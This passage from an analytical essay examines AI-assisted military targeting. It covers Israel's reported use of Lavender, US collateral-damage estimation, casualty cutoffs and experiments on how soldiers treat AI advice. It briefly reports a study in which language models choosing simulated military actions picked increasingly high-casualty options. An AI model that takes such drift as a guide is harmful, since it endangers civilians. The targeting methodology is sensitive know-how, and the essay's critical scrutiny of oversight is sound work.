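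His figures give each target nearly 17 minutes of a lawyer's time, which is less damning than he suggests. That is very little time for testing the facts about an unfamiliar apartment block, but it might be enough to recheck a known rocket site. If all 50 lawyers had worked on targeting in two shifts, the figure would be 42 minutes. In those days, the air force also bombed many targets that staff had vetted before the war. The calculation cannot be used to check B.'s account, because it covers the first 100 hours and the officers say wholesale approval of Lavender's lists began about two weeks into the war.

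Elliott raised a different concern that bears more directly on Schmitt's reply. Mimran and Gal Dahan had described another Israeli tool, Fire Factory, as combining two phases of the targeting cycle, developing targets and choosing the means to strike them. Elliott thinks intelligence staff and operations staff should be clearly distinct, so that the people who want to strike do not also decide who qualifies as a target. If software merges two stages, a target may formally pass through seven stages but get fewer than seven separate reviews.

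A former judge advocate named Cox, replying beneath Elliott's essay, called that separation misguided. He wrote that in his experience the two staffs work side by side, and that keeping them apart would increase the danger to civilians. He also disputed that a lawyer must see every file. He called this best practice when there are few targets, but said it is not always possible. He added that the fighting in Gaza was on a far larger scale than the late stage of the war in Afghanistan, where he had worked.

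Cox meant this as a defence of the IDF, but it weakens the argument that later steps make up for a hasty first one. If an army working at full capacity may reasonably leave out the lawyer, legal review is most likely to be missing when the earlier checks are shortest. Cox took part in thousands of file reviews and very often found problems that people without his specialist experience would have missed. On several occasions, he wrote, his objections averted a strike that would undoubtedly have killed or injured civilians. This is good testimony that a lawyer's time on a file can change the outcome. His defence of the IDF also conflicts with Merriam's description of an Israeli system in which lawyers reviewed each planned target, unless the Israelis relaxed that practice in 2023 or had enough reservists to maintain it.

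### Who was in a position to know

The military official's claim that the film's witnesses saw only the first stage is plausible for many of them. Intelligence units divide up their work, and an analyst who passes on a name may never learn what the lawyer said. B. could reliably report the 20 seconds he spent on each target, but not how long the collateral damage check took afterward, unless he did that too.

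The claim fits some witnesses better than others. *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), which draws on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, describes one who knew in real time, in hundreds of cases, that a family was going about its normal life. He could hear a television, a prayer or a crying baby, and then he gave the clearance to bomb. This sounds like the sixth stage, the last check before a strike. An officer in the 2024 article likewise said that they had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes. The IDF says that only operational commanders approve strikes. The soldier and the IDF could both be right if "clearance" meant confirming that the target was at home. The commander would have needed that confirmation to go ahead, but it would not have been enough, and the soldier may not have known what else the commander considered.

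The 24 soldiers and the six officers should not be counted as 30 separate witnesses, because the two groups probably overlap. Abraham and Szor write that they had published some of the testimonies earlier as investigative reports. The same journalist interviewed both groups, and all the witnesses are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their rank or duties. Cox warned that unnamed sources may or may not have extensive personal knowledge. The official also complained that the film-makers had not put their allegations to the army before release, though the 2024 article did print the army's denial.

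This testimony is more credible than anonymous criticism usually is, because several of the witnesses were not critics. B. said that the statistical method had "proven itself", and that he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. The officer who did not want to spend time on junior militants was defending the policy. People who approve of a practice have little reason to make it sound more careless than it was. The army has an interest in describing its procedures as they appear in the directive, and its official knew the film he was answering only from press coverage and other people's accounts.

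Neither side gives a distribution of review times, which is the evidence the question most requires. B.'s figure is one officer's usual time for one check, on one class of target, during part of the war. The official's seven stages could take a week or ten minutes. Even an average would be a poor guide if the army treated senior and junior targets as differently as its officers say. Suppose that one target in fifty is a senior commander who gets two hours of review, and the other 49 are junior militants who get one minute each. The average is about 3.4 minutes, although no target gets a review of that length.

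## Collateral-damage software and the proportionality judgment

B. said that an examination of collateral damage followed his 20-second check. How much scrutiny such an examination adds depends on how staff estimate casualties and what the commander does with the estimate. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Damage Estimate Methodology* (2015) describes the American method in detail, though US commands now use a later, classified version, according to Defense Daily.

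### From weapon radius to casualty figure

The analyst works through five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are civilians or protected buildings within range of the weapon's effects? Would a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, reduce the harm and still achieve the mission? If not, how many civilian casualties are likely? Would that harm be excessive, and does a more senior commander have to decide?

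For the second question, the analyst looks up the weapon's collateral effects radius, the distance within which the risk to civilians is above a set limit. The radius combines the reach of the blast and fragments with the weapon's likely error. That error depends on how far the weapon may land from its aimpoint and how far the target's recorded position may be from its true one:

total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

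The delivery error, location error and total error are each a radius that should cover 90 per cent of cases. The total is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other two, so a delivery error of six metres and a location error of eight metres give a total of ten metres.

The analyst draws the radius around the target and looks for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it. The first radius is large enough to cover nearly every conventional weapon in the US inventory. If it contains no civilian objects and the target raises no special concerns, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise the analyst narrows the choice of weapon, for example to guided weapons only, then to a particular warhead, then to a fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground or inside the target.

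If civilian buildings are still within the radius, or the target itself has a civilian use, the analyst estimates casualties. The analyst starts with each building's floor area and a table of how many people such buildings usually hold per 1,000 square feet by day, in the evening and at night. Staff may replace the table's figure if they have observed how people use the building.

Planners can reduce the collateral-damage estimate by choosing another hour, a smaller warhead or a different aimpoint. They can also change the direction of attack, because most of the lethal effects travel forward. Some choices protect one group but put another at greater risk. A bomb that explodes in the air does less damage to buildings, but its fragments are more dangerous to people outside.

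The method does not account for unpredictable passers-by, weapon malfunctions, or secondary explosions. If the target is a warehouse full of rockets, leaving out secondary explosions could be the most serious of these omissions. The analyst also checks only that someone has identified the target, and does not repeat the identification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, so even a perfect estimate would not prevent the most common error.

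In dynamic targeting, aircrew or a controller on the ground may make a quick estimate and give it verbally. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a "degraded mode" that carries more risk.

### A correct calculation with the wrong number of people

Software can almost instantly draw the radius, look up the tables, multiply the floor areas and repeat the calculation for a different bomb or time of day. It helps less with the slower tasks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe working out how nearby buildings are constructed as time-consuming and dependent on intelligence. Image recognition may shorten that task, but learning when a family is at home can still take days of observation.

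Suppose the suspected rocket warehouse has a house 30 metres away and a workshop 50 metres away. The house has 2,000 square feet of floor space, and the table gives one person per 1,000 square feet by day and three at night for the same area. The workshop has 4,000 square feet, with three people per 1,000 by day and nobody at night. A large bomb has an effects radius of 60 metres and a small one 40 metres. For simplicity, assume everyone in a building within the radius becomes a casualty.

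Unknown to the analyst, 15 displaced people have moved into the house and stay there day and night.

| Option | Estimated casualties | Casualties with the 15 extra people |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb, day | 14 | 29 |
| Large bomb, night | 6 | 21 |
| Small bomb, day | 2 | 17 |
| Small bomb, night | 6 | 21 |

The software ranks the options correctly, since the small bomb by day does the least harm in both columns. But the estimate for that option is two casualties, and the true figure is 17. Comparing more bombs and more hours would not reveal the mistake, because every option that puts the house within the radius relies on the same wrong figure. Finding the mistake requires someone to look at the house, and an analyst who has saved an hour on collation could use that hour to count the people there in recent drone video.

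### More options and more civilians found

The example also supports using the tools. A planner working by hand with little time might have calculated only the large bomb at night and stopped at six. With all four results on the screen, the commander can ask why the strike should not wait until morning. This is a review of precautions, which Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* describes as more protective in practice than the proportionality rule.

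Software might also find civilians in or near a target. In June 2025 Palantir's engineers demonstrated Target Workbench, an application used by the US Air Force, and described it to Air & Space Forces Magazine. According to the company, its Collateral Concern Check searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. The check always uses the no-strike list, along with any other data the customer selects. Because that list can be out of date, users can add phone locations, recent photographs or reports from aid workers. Optional AI tools search such material for signs of civilians, including people passing through, and the user confirms or rejects the results.

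If the tools work as Palantir describes, they help with one of the gaps in the 2015 method. An aid worker's report on displaced families, in a PDF that no analyst had time to open, could change the estimate from two to 17. Checking each detection would take time, but that time would be spent on the target under review.

These are a vendor's claims, and the magazine's article gives no figures for how many civilians the tools find or miss, or how often they raise false alarms. The customer also decides how far to search, in which data and how often, so one command could run the same check much more thoroughly than another. A search may find nobody because the house is empty, or because nobody there has a working phone. An outside team could test the tools on past strikes for which investigators later established who was in the building.

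Lauren Spink of the non-profit Center for Civilians in Conflict told the magazine that AI could help armed forces reduce civilian casualties, for instance by modelling local building materials more accurately. She also saw a tension between the speed AI offers and the need to study the civilian surroundings thoroughly.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) independently tested general-purpose language models that chose military actions in 90 simulated crises. The average casualty score of their choices rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. It also varied by model, from 17.6 for Gemini 2.5 to 28.4 for LLaMA 3.1. These results are a reason to test any language model that proposes options for a strike, because a reviewer who compares only the options on the screen may not notice that all of them have become more harmful. They are not evidence about Target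 Workbench, since none of the models was collateral-damage software and newer models have replaced them.

### Casualty thresholds and who approves the strike

An army can use the estimate to decide who must approve a strike. The 2015 American method did this with the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a number in the rules of engagement for a particular operation. If the estimate exceeded the cutoff, the strike went to a more senior level for review, unless orders had delegated that authority. The Pentagon dropped the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily, but the size of the expected harm can still send a decision up the chain of command. In Lawfare, a former Navy lawyer who advised on strikes between 2006 and 2016 describes a film scene in which a legal adviser tells a commander that the likely collateral damage requires approval from someone higher. The lawyer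 says the real process is not so different.

A cutoff can protect civilians. Sarah Holewinski, of Human Rights Watch, told Defense Daily that without a cutoff or something like it, nothing forces a discussion of how many civilian casualties are acceptable in a given theatre.

The protection depends on how high the estimate of civilian casualties must be before a strike goes to a senior commander. Suppose junior commanders spend five minutes reviewing a strike and senior ones spend an hour. Of 100 proposed strikes, 40 have estimates above five civilians, and ten of those have estimates above 20. With a cutoff of five, the average review takes 27 minutes. With a cutoff of 20 and the same staff and software, it takes ten and a half minutes.

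Software can have a similar effect when the cutoff stays the same. With a cutoff of five, bombing the warehouse at night requires senior approval because the estimate is six, while using the small bomb by day doesn't because the estimate is two. Normally this is a good incentive, because it rewards planners for finding the less harmful option. In this case it also removes a review in which a senior officer might have asked when anyone last looked at the house.

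Quick recalculation also makes it easier to try different assumptions until the estimate falls below the cutoff. An army that recorded every calculation, not just the final one, could see whether its planners were looking for the least harmful strike or just adjusting assumptions to get under the cutoff.

Making collateral-damage estimates more accurate can have mixed effects. An expert quoted by Defense Daily said that correcting overestimates would give commanders more freedom to strike, while correcting underestimates would fix an error that endangers civilians. Correcting overestimates would move some strikes below the cutoff, reducing senior review of them.

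### Whether a number replaces the judgment

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, accepts that decision support may help protect civilians but warns that it can reduce proportionality to a calculation. The law requires a commander to judge each attack in its context, whereas a cutoff sets a fixed benchmark. In Dorsey's view, AI worsens the problem by producing more estimates, faster, and presenting them as optimised answers.

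Dorsey also describes anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. A commander who has seen an estimate of two may settle on three or four after learning that displaced families have arrived, even though the evidence supports 17. Dorsey adds that commanders who usually follow the software's recommendations may, over time, lose the ability to make the assessment themselves.

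The casualty estimate cannot settle whether a strike on the warehouse would be proportionate. The same six expected deaths might not be excessive if the warehouse holds 200 rockets that a unit is about to fire at a city, but might well be if trucks have taken all but three away. As the Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* points out, the attacker must also assess the value of the expected military advantage, and collateral-damage software does not supply that.

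Taylor Woodcock considers software that would go further and recommend whether an attack is proportionate. According to a summary by the Asser Institute (2023), where she is a researcher, Woodcock concludes that such systems cannot make the contextual value judgments that the law requires. She also warns that their recommendations could influence the person deciding, even though the software may be biased, unreliable on a battlefield and unexplainable in its results. Her objection is strong against a program that displays "proportionate" beside a target but weaker against one that only estimates how many people are in a house, although bias and unreliability matter there too.

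Official doctrine, like the critics, treats the casualty estimate as an aid to the commander's judgment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that staff must never present it as a precise casualty count. The French armed forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), calls its method a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework". The dispute is about how commanders use the estimate when they have many strikes to approve and little time. Dorsey's paper is an argument about risks and does not measure how often commanders defer to the estimate.

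A numerical estimate also has advantages. A commander told only that "some civilians" are nearby may imagine two or twenty. Anchoring can also make commanders more cautious if the first estimate is high. A number can be checked, whereas it is difficult to tell afterwards what a commander meant by "acceptable".

### Israel's limit of 20

The same issue is central to the dispute over Israel's order of 7 October 2023, which Kingsley's investigation for The New York Times described in December 2024. The order raised the limit from between zero and five civilians per strike to 20, according to Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct 7* (2024), but Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a rise from one to 15 for each high-level Hamas operative.

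The army also removed a daily limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger in total, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. A daily limit gives commanders a reason to compare strikes and drop the less valuable ones. Without it, they can approve each strike on its own, however many there are. From November 2023, the army halved the number of civilians that officers could put at risk in attacks on low-level targets.

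The investigation also found that the army often estimated how many civilians were present from a statistical model based on mobile phone use, instead of extensive surveillance of the building. Such an estimate can be right for a neighbourhood and wrong for most of its buildings. If 100 buildings normally hold ten people each, and phone data correctly show that 80 per cent of the residents have left, the model gives two people per building. But the 200 who remain could have gathered in ten buildings, 20 in each, leaving the other 90 empty. A strike on an occupied building would then endanger 20 people when the estimate was two. Strikes on militants at home with their families are aimed at occupied buildings, so the errors would not cancel out over many strikes.

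In a detailed reply published in January 2025, the IDF (2025) denied giving officers a sweeping authority to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. It wrote that thresholds in its regulations determine which level of command may approve an attack, as in other Western armies, and that they never relieve a commander of the duty to make an individual proportionality assessment. It also denied authorising any attack aimed only at a single Hamas commander when it expected the attack to endanger more than 100 people.

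It did not deny using neighbourhood evacuation rates, but described this as an "occasional reliance". It argued that the law requires commanders to use the information reasonably available, that intelligence about a specific building can also be wrong or outdated, and that its methods had been highly accurate, though it gave no accuracy figures. It added that it used further precautions, such as visual surveillance and careful timing, when circumstances allowed.

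The Times had reported that officers often lacked the time or resources for certain ways of assessing casualties. In its reply, the IDF accepted that this was true of "certain phases of the conflict" but said that it did not violate the law. So by the army's own account, some civilian harm assessments did not use available methods because time or resources were short, even though its analysts had software to speed up their work. Faster collation might not have helped if the army was short of drones, since analysts cannot watch a house without a camera above it. If it was short of officers or analysts, the time saved was not spent on the reviews that needed it.

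As with the 20-second checks, the rules do not show what officers did. An officer required to assess each strike could still have treated an estimate of 19 as permission to carry it out.

### Refusals below the limit

A collateral-damage estimate encourages further review when it shows the commander how old the imagery is, where the occupancy figure came from and which alternatives planners rejected. The American method requires some of this disclosure. Analysts must warn the commander if they have no imagery less than 90 days old, and must explain the assumptions behind any measures they took to reduce the harm. The commander can then ask for another look at the target or delay the strike. If staff pass on only a figure and whether it is below the limit, the commander has little to question, and the review tends to end there.

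An army could check whether individual assessments affect its decisions by counting the strikes that commanders refused as disproportionate despite an estimate below the limit. Suppose its records cover 1,000 proposed strikes with estimates between ten and 20, and commanders approved every one, whether the target was a rocket battery or a junior militant at home. It would then be hard to believe that the individual assessments made any difference. If commanders accepted 15 expected deaths for the battery but refused them for the militant, they were weighing harm against military advantage, as the IDF says its rules require. The count should include strikes that planners withdrew after a lawyer or commander objected, because otherwise an effective review could appear to have refused nothing.

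## Experiments on how people judge AI-recommended targets

Researchers have directly tested when soldiers and cadets refuse recommended targets by showing them invented targets and varying the source of the advice. They look for automation bias, which is trusting a machine's advice too much, and for algorithm aversion, which is rejecting or discounting sound advice because it comes from a machine. The experiments mostly suggest algorithm aversion, although critics of AI-assisted targeting mostly fear automation bias, and the reported 20-second checks in Gaza seem to support their concern.

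Three research teams used military participants. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran two experiments with Israeli military personnel for *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested Australian officer cadets for *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre.

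| Study | Participants | Task | What the AI supplied | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve or refuse a strike | The intelligence on the target, in place of a human analyst | Willingness to approve |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile | Advice after the participant's first answer | Whether the participant changed the answer |
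| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 cadets | Shoot or hold fire while watching a video | Labels on objects in the picture | Whether the decision was right |

### Whether soldiers trust a machine less than an analyst

The Israeli experiments most closely resemble the review of a real target. The team rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI system that armed forces use in targeting, and asked participants to judge proposed strikes. Some participants received the intelligence from human officers and others from the system. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left open whether soldiers would defer to the machine because it looked objective, or prefer people because machines have limits and nobody is clearly responsible for their errors.

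Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people than from AI. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, which is when a careful proportionality assessment matters most. Shereshevsky found no automation bias, but calls this a single study with clear limitations and describes the direction of the difference but not its size.

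In the second experiment, the team added an explanation to each recommendation. Participants saw three pieces of source data for each strike, according to a reader's notes on the paper posted under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The three researchers write in the abstract that explanation reduced the preference for human analysts, while Shereshevsky writes elsewhere that more detail eliminated it. Both could be true if the remaining preference was too small to detect.

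These results are good evidence against the claim that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. They are weaker evidence that soldiers review targets closely, because a soldier who distrusts machines can refuse a target without reading anything. The comparison with human analysts also doesn't show whether participants were careful enough with either source. If they approved 90 of 100 strikes that analysts proposed and 80 of 100 that the system proposed, they would be averse to the algorithm, but 80 might still be far too many.

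According to the same reader's notes, people who were vengeful towards the adversary, politically conservative or male tended to approve more often. This fits B.'s remark that he trusted the statistics more than he trusted a soldier who had just lost a friend. So the resistance a proposal meets may depend on who is on duty.

At West Point, it made almost no difference whether advice came from an algorithm or a human analyst. Cadets changed their answer in 6.5 per cent of cases after advice from the algorithm and 6.1 per cent after advice from the analyst, a gap that could easily be chance. Following the advice did not require them to accept civilian deaths. Shereshevsky argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high, which would explain why the Israeli participants were averse to advice from a machine and the cadets were not.

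### How often cadets followed wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues ran their survey in May 2025 in an international relations course that every West Point cadet takes. Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 completed the survey. The public sample came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only the 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

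Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten more aircraft. They had either 10 or 7 seconds for each, and parts of the picture were hidden. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then keep or change their answer. The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing and training.

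Cadets changed their answer in 6.5 per cent of cases overall, compared with 11.6 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues give higher figures in their summary tables, 14 and 23 per cent, and do not explain the discrepancy. Cadets switched much less often than the public in both sets of figures.

Because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, Kahn and colleagues looked at the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9 per cent).

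These percentages understate the risk. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of receiving AI advice, we would expect about 524 easy trials with advice. The 516 therefore seem to include all such trials, even those in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on only the trials with wrong advice. They estimated the chance of following that advice at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

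The cadets may have done better partly because they were more skilled at the task. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this effect, and the cadets still did better after that adjustment.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI probably helped, but acknowledge that their study cannot prove it. In their own regression, participants' measured knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, so that part of the explanation has little support. People also became much more familiar with AI over the three years between the surveys, which may matter too. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft by its wings and tail does not depend on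 knowing about technology.

The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers told them the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to listen more to an adviser with a better record. But the cadets were relying on a description they could not check, and in this experiment it had no connection with accuracy, because the advice was right or wrong at random in both cases.

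Reviewers in a headquarters also depend on claims about accuracy from superiors or vendors. The 90 per cent figure for Lavender was one such claim, and an officer could act on it without irrational faith in machines.

### When people ignore good advice

Rejecting a machine's advice can also kill civilians. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgment instead.

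They report that cadets rejected right AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The 44.4 per cent is probably too high. If the AI was right in half of the 516 trials, cadets received right advice about 258 times, and the 229 responses counted as rejections would be 89 per cent of those. Many of the 229 were probably not rejections, because the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

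A rough correction assumes that cadets were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, so that about 199 of the 258 first answers were already right. Good advice could have corrected the other 59, but cadets did not take it in about 30 of those cases. On the same assumption, cadets gave up a right answer for wrong advice in about 20 of 199 cases. Kahn and colleagues' conclusion therefore probably still holds, but the 44 per cent should not be quoted as the share of good advice that cadets refused. They acknowledge that some people may not have switched because they were confident in their first answer, not because they distrusted the machine.

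The Australian cadets used the AI even less. Each played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon, 500 metres from colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and clicked a mouse to fire. In each clip of about 20 seconds, a stranger approached with a rifle or a camera, or walked past with a gun or a phone. The cadets were allowed to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. The researchers made 24 versions of the clips, eight with correct labels, eight with wrong labels and eight with none. The labels imitated the output of object-recognition software and gave no ethical or legal advice, so the cadets had to decide for themselves whether the rules allowed them to shoot.

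The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often cadets decided correctly. In the clear clips, cadets were right 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with none and 75.9 per cent with wrong ones. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see too well to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for a second group of 27. The labels still had no significant effect, but this group made only 324 decisions, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

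After each clip, the cadets reported how the labels had affected them. When a clear clip had correct labels, they answered "not at all" 51.8 per cent of the time. With blurred clips, they gave that answer less often. Cadets reported that correct labels had helped in 37.7 per cent of cases and that wrong labels had hurt in 45.2 per cent. These are the cadets' own impressions, but their decisions did not change measurably.

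Correct labels could have prevented serious mistakes in one set of clips, in which a stranger in military clothing carried an unusually shaped camera. The researchers' model for the clear clips estimates that cadets made the right decision 94 per cent of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only 32 per cent of the time when the stranger carried the camera. They therefore shot the person with the camera about two times in three. Correct labels did not detectably reduce this error. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the cadets as hesitant to pull the trigger, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. The cadets also remained highly confident when they were wrong, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to the quality of a review.

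*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter article on the same experiments by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, suggests two explanations. The researchers had told the cadets that labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore every label. People also tend to trust what they see for themselves over second-hand information, especially when the stakes are high. Dobos and colleagues point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume that soldiers will pay attention to it.

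Both groups of cadets had the picture on the screen in front of them. An officer checking a name on Lavender's list sees the evidence that a man belongs to an armed group only by opening intercepted calls and database entries. The cadet experiments test whether people will follow a machine against evidence they have already seen, but not whether they will look for that evidence. The Israeli officers described a failure to look, which can happen without any special trust in machines if officers lack time or are ordered not to bother.

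The West Point experiment also did not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system gave no warning. Such errors matter a great deal for collateral damage because a planner may not look for civilians around a warehouse if software has searched the area and flagged none. Participants who correctly reject bad advice could still make this mistake, since there is no advice to reject.

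### When explanations raise the approval rate

The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* presents explanation as a way to reduce aversion and promote "more thoughtful evaluations". Participants became more willing to approve AI-recommended strikes, but this does not by itself show that they evaluated the strikes better. A merely persuasive explanation would raise approvals of all proposals, while a good one should raise approvals of sound proposals and lower approvals of unsound ones.

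Suppose a system proposes 100 strikes, of which 80 are sound and 20 are based on a mistake.

| Condition | Sound strikes approved | Mistaken strikes approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60 |
| Persuasive explanation | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75 |
| Informative explanation | 72 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 75 |

Either explanation raises approvals from 60 to 75. Compared with no explanation, the persuasive one leads to three more mistaken strikes, and the informative one prevents nine. A smaller gap between human and machine advice is consistent with both, so distinguishing them requires an experiment that counts right and wrong approvals separately, as Kahn and colleagues did with the aircraft.

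Kahn and colleagues cite research by Romeo and Conti which suggests that the most effective designs get users to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that take too much mental effort, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An officer shown three well-chosen pieces of source data might open the original recording, or might think the data so complete that there is no need to.

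The choice of data also matters. An explanation could show three genuine signs that the warehouse holds rockets and omit the report about the families inside. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier on Security who has worked with intelligence analysts, similarly argues that analysts used to be able to check a report by tracing it back through a chain of people, but now may see some inputs without knowing what the software has left out.

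The Israeli result gives some support to the premise that fuller information improves review. Details about the sources affected people's decisions, which would not have happened if everyone had approved targets automatically.

### A few decisions or a whole shift

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. The Australian cadets watched 12 clips, about four minutes of video if they never fired. In Gaza, by contrast, B. did dozens of checks a day, and a reviewer in the opening days of the war with Iran may have faced far more. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues acknowledge that their clips were too short to tire anyone. Some cadets found the clips too slow and felt no urgency. The researchers suspect that people with less time would rely on the labels more.

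How tired reviewers behave probably depends on what happens when they do nothing. If a proposal goes ahead unless someone objects, fatigue leads to more approvals. If approval requires a written reason for each target, fatigue may lead to a longer queue or to copied reasons. Participants in the experiments had to make an active decision every time, with no queue waiting.

The error rates were also unrealistic. About half of the AI advice at West Point and half of the Australian labels were wrong, compared with about one name in ten in the Israeli army's sample from Lavender. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. An officer who has checked 40 good recommendations in a row has less reason to check the next one carefully. A more accurate tool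 could therefore reduce the total number of mistakes but make each remaining one harder to catch.

Many of the Australian cadets reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing a mistake, even when later labels were correct. They could notice mistakes because the object was visible in the video. A targeting officer who misses a mistaken identification may never learn of it, or may learn of it months later from an investigation. Officers could therefore keep trusting a tool because nobody had checked its output closely enough to find the mistakes.

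The order of the steps also matters. Participants in the West Point experiment committed to an answer before they received any advice, so they always made an independent judgment first. A reviewer of an AI-generated target normally starts with the machine's suggestion. An army could hide the suggestion until an analyst has judged the raw intelligence, but analysts would then have to do the long search through that intelligence again.

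Participants also knew they were being studied and faced no consequences for a wrong answer. The cadets earned a small course credit for completing the survey, whatever they answered. One commenter on Schneier on Security wondered whether the Israeli personnel would have behaved differently without an audience. Being watched could make people more careful, and the lack of real consequences could make them less so. It is impossible to say which effect was stronger.

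A greater difference is that no superior was demanding more targets. Kahn and colleagues recognise this limit, writing that if procedures instruct soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, a decision higher up causes the resulting errors, rather than an individual's bias. Citing The Washington Post, they believe that early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They also believe that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

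That reading does not resolve the central concern about Gaza. Even if officers there had rejected wrong advice as often as the West Point cadets, who did so about eleven times in twelve, that would have done little for a man whom Lavender had misidentified, because the voice check could not expose the mistake. The experiments therefore weaken one explanation for hasty approval, that people naturally defer to computers, but they do little to challenge the testimony about orders and quotas.

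### What the experiments leave out about saved time

The argument that AI frees time for closer review has four premises, and these experiments bear only on the last, that more time and fuller information make the review better. No participant had to collate intelligence, so none could save time by using the AI or decide how to use the time saved. The researchers, rather than a commander, decided how many cases each person would see. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an essay from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research centre, says that in a perfect world users' time would be freed for choices such as legal compliance.

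The results are mixed even for that last premise. Source details changed the decisions of Israeli personnel, but correct labels did not measurably help the Australian cadets. None of the main comparisons was between a short review and a long one, so they cannot show how much more time a reviewer needs to catch another mistake.

A direct test would need a longer exercise. Researchers could give 80 intelligence officers an eight-hour shift. Half would collate target folders by hand, and the other half would receive folders from an AI tool. In each half, 20 officers would have a fixed list of ten targets, and the other 20 would have a queue that never ran out. Some folders would contain a planted mistake, such as a phone that had changed owners, which an officer could discover only by opening the raw intelligence. The researchers would record the minutes each officer spent on each target, the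 files opened and the planted mistakes caught.

If Schmitt is right about freed time, officers with the tool and a fixed list should spend longer judging each target and catch more of the mistakes than officers who collate by hand. Officers with the tool and an endless queue would show whether that benefit survives when there is always another target. They might catch just as many mistakes per hundred targets, which would be a strong result for the tools, or they might speed up and miss more. The experiment would not show whether commanders in a war would give officers a fixed list or an endless queue, because the researchers would assign these conditions themselves.

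## Civilian harm records and investigated strikes

If AI has led to closer review of each target, records of real strikes should show fewer cases in which analysts mistook a civilian for a fighter or relied on an old picture, because reviewers with more time should catch more of these mistakes. The records also cover what the experiments left out, above all errors that kill people and superiors who want more targets.

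The total number of mistaken strikes is a poor measure of how well an army reviews its targets, because it also depends on the number of strikes. Suppose four of every 100 proposed targets are mistaken, and that a short review catches one of the four while a long review catches three. An army that switches from short to long reviews but goes from 100 proposed targets to 300 still carries out three mistaken strikes, even though the rate has fallen from three per 100 proposed targets to one.

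The rate of civilian harm per strike measures scrutiny only indirectly. Harm can fall because the air force uses smaller bombs or residents have fled. It can rise because commanders knowingly accept more of it, even when reviews take as long as before. A mistaken strike on an empty house harms nobody and may never enter the records.

### Somalia before and after Maven

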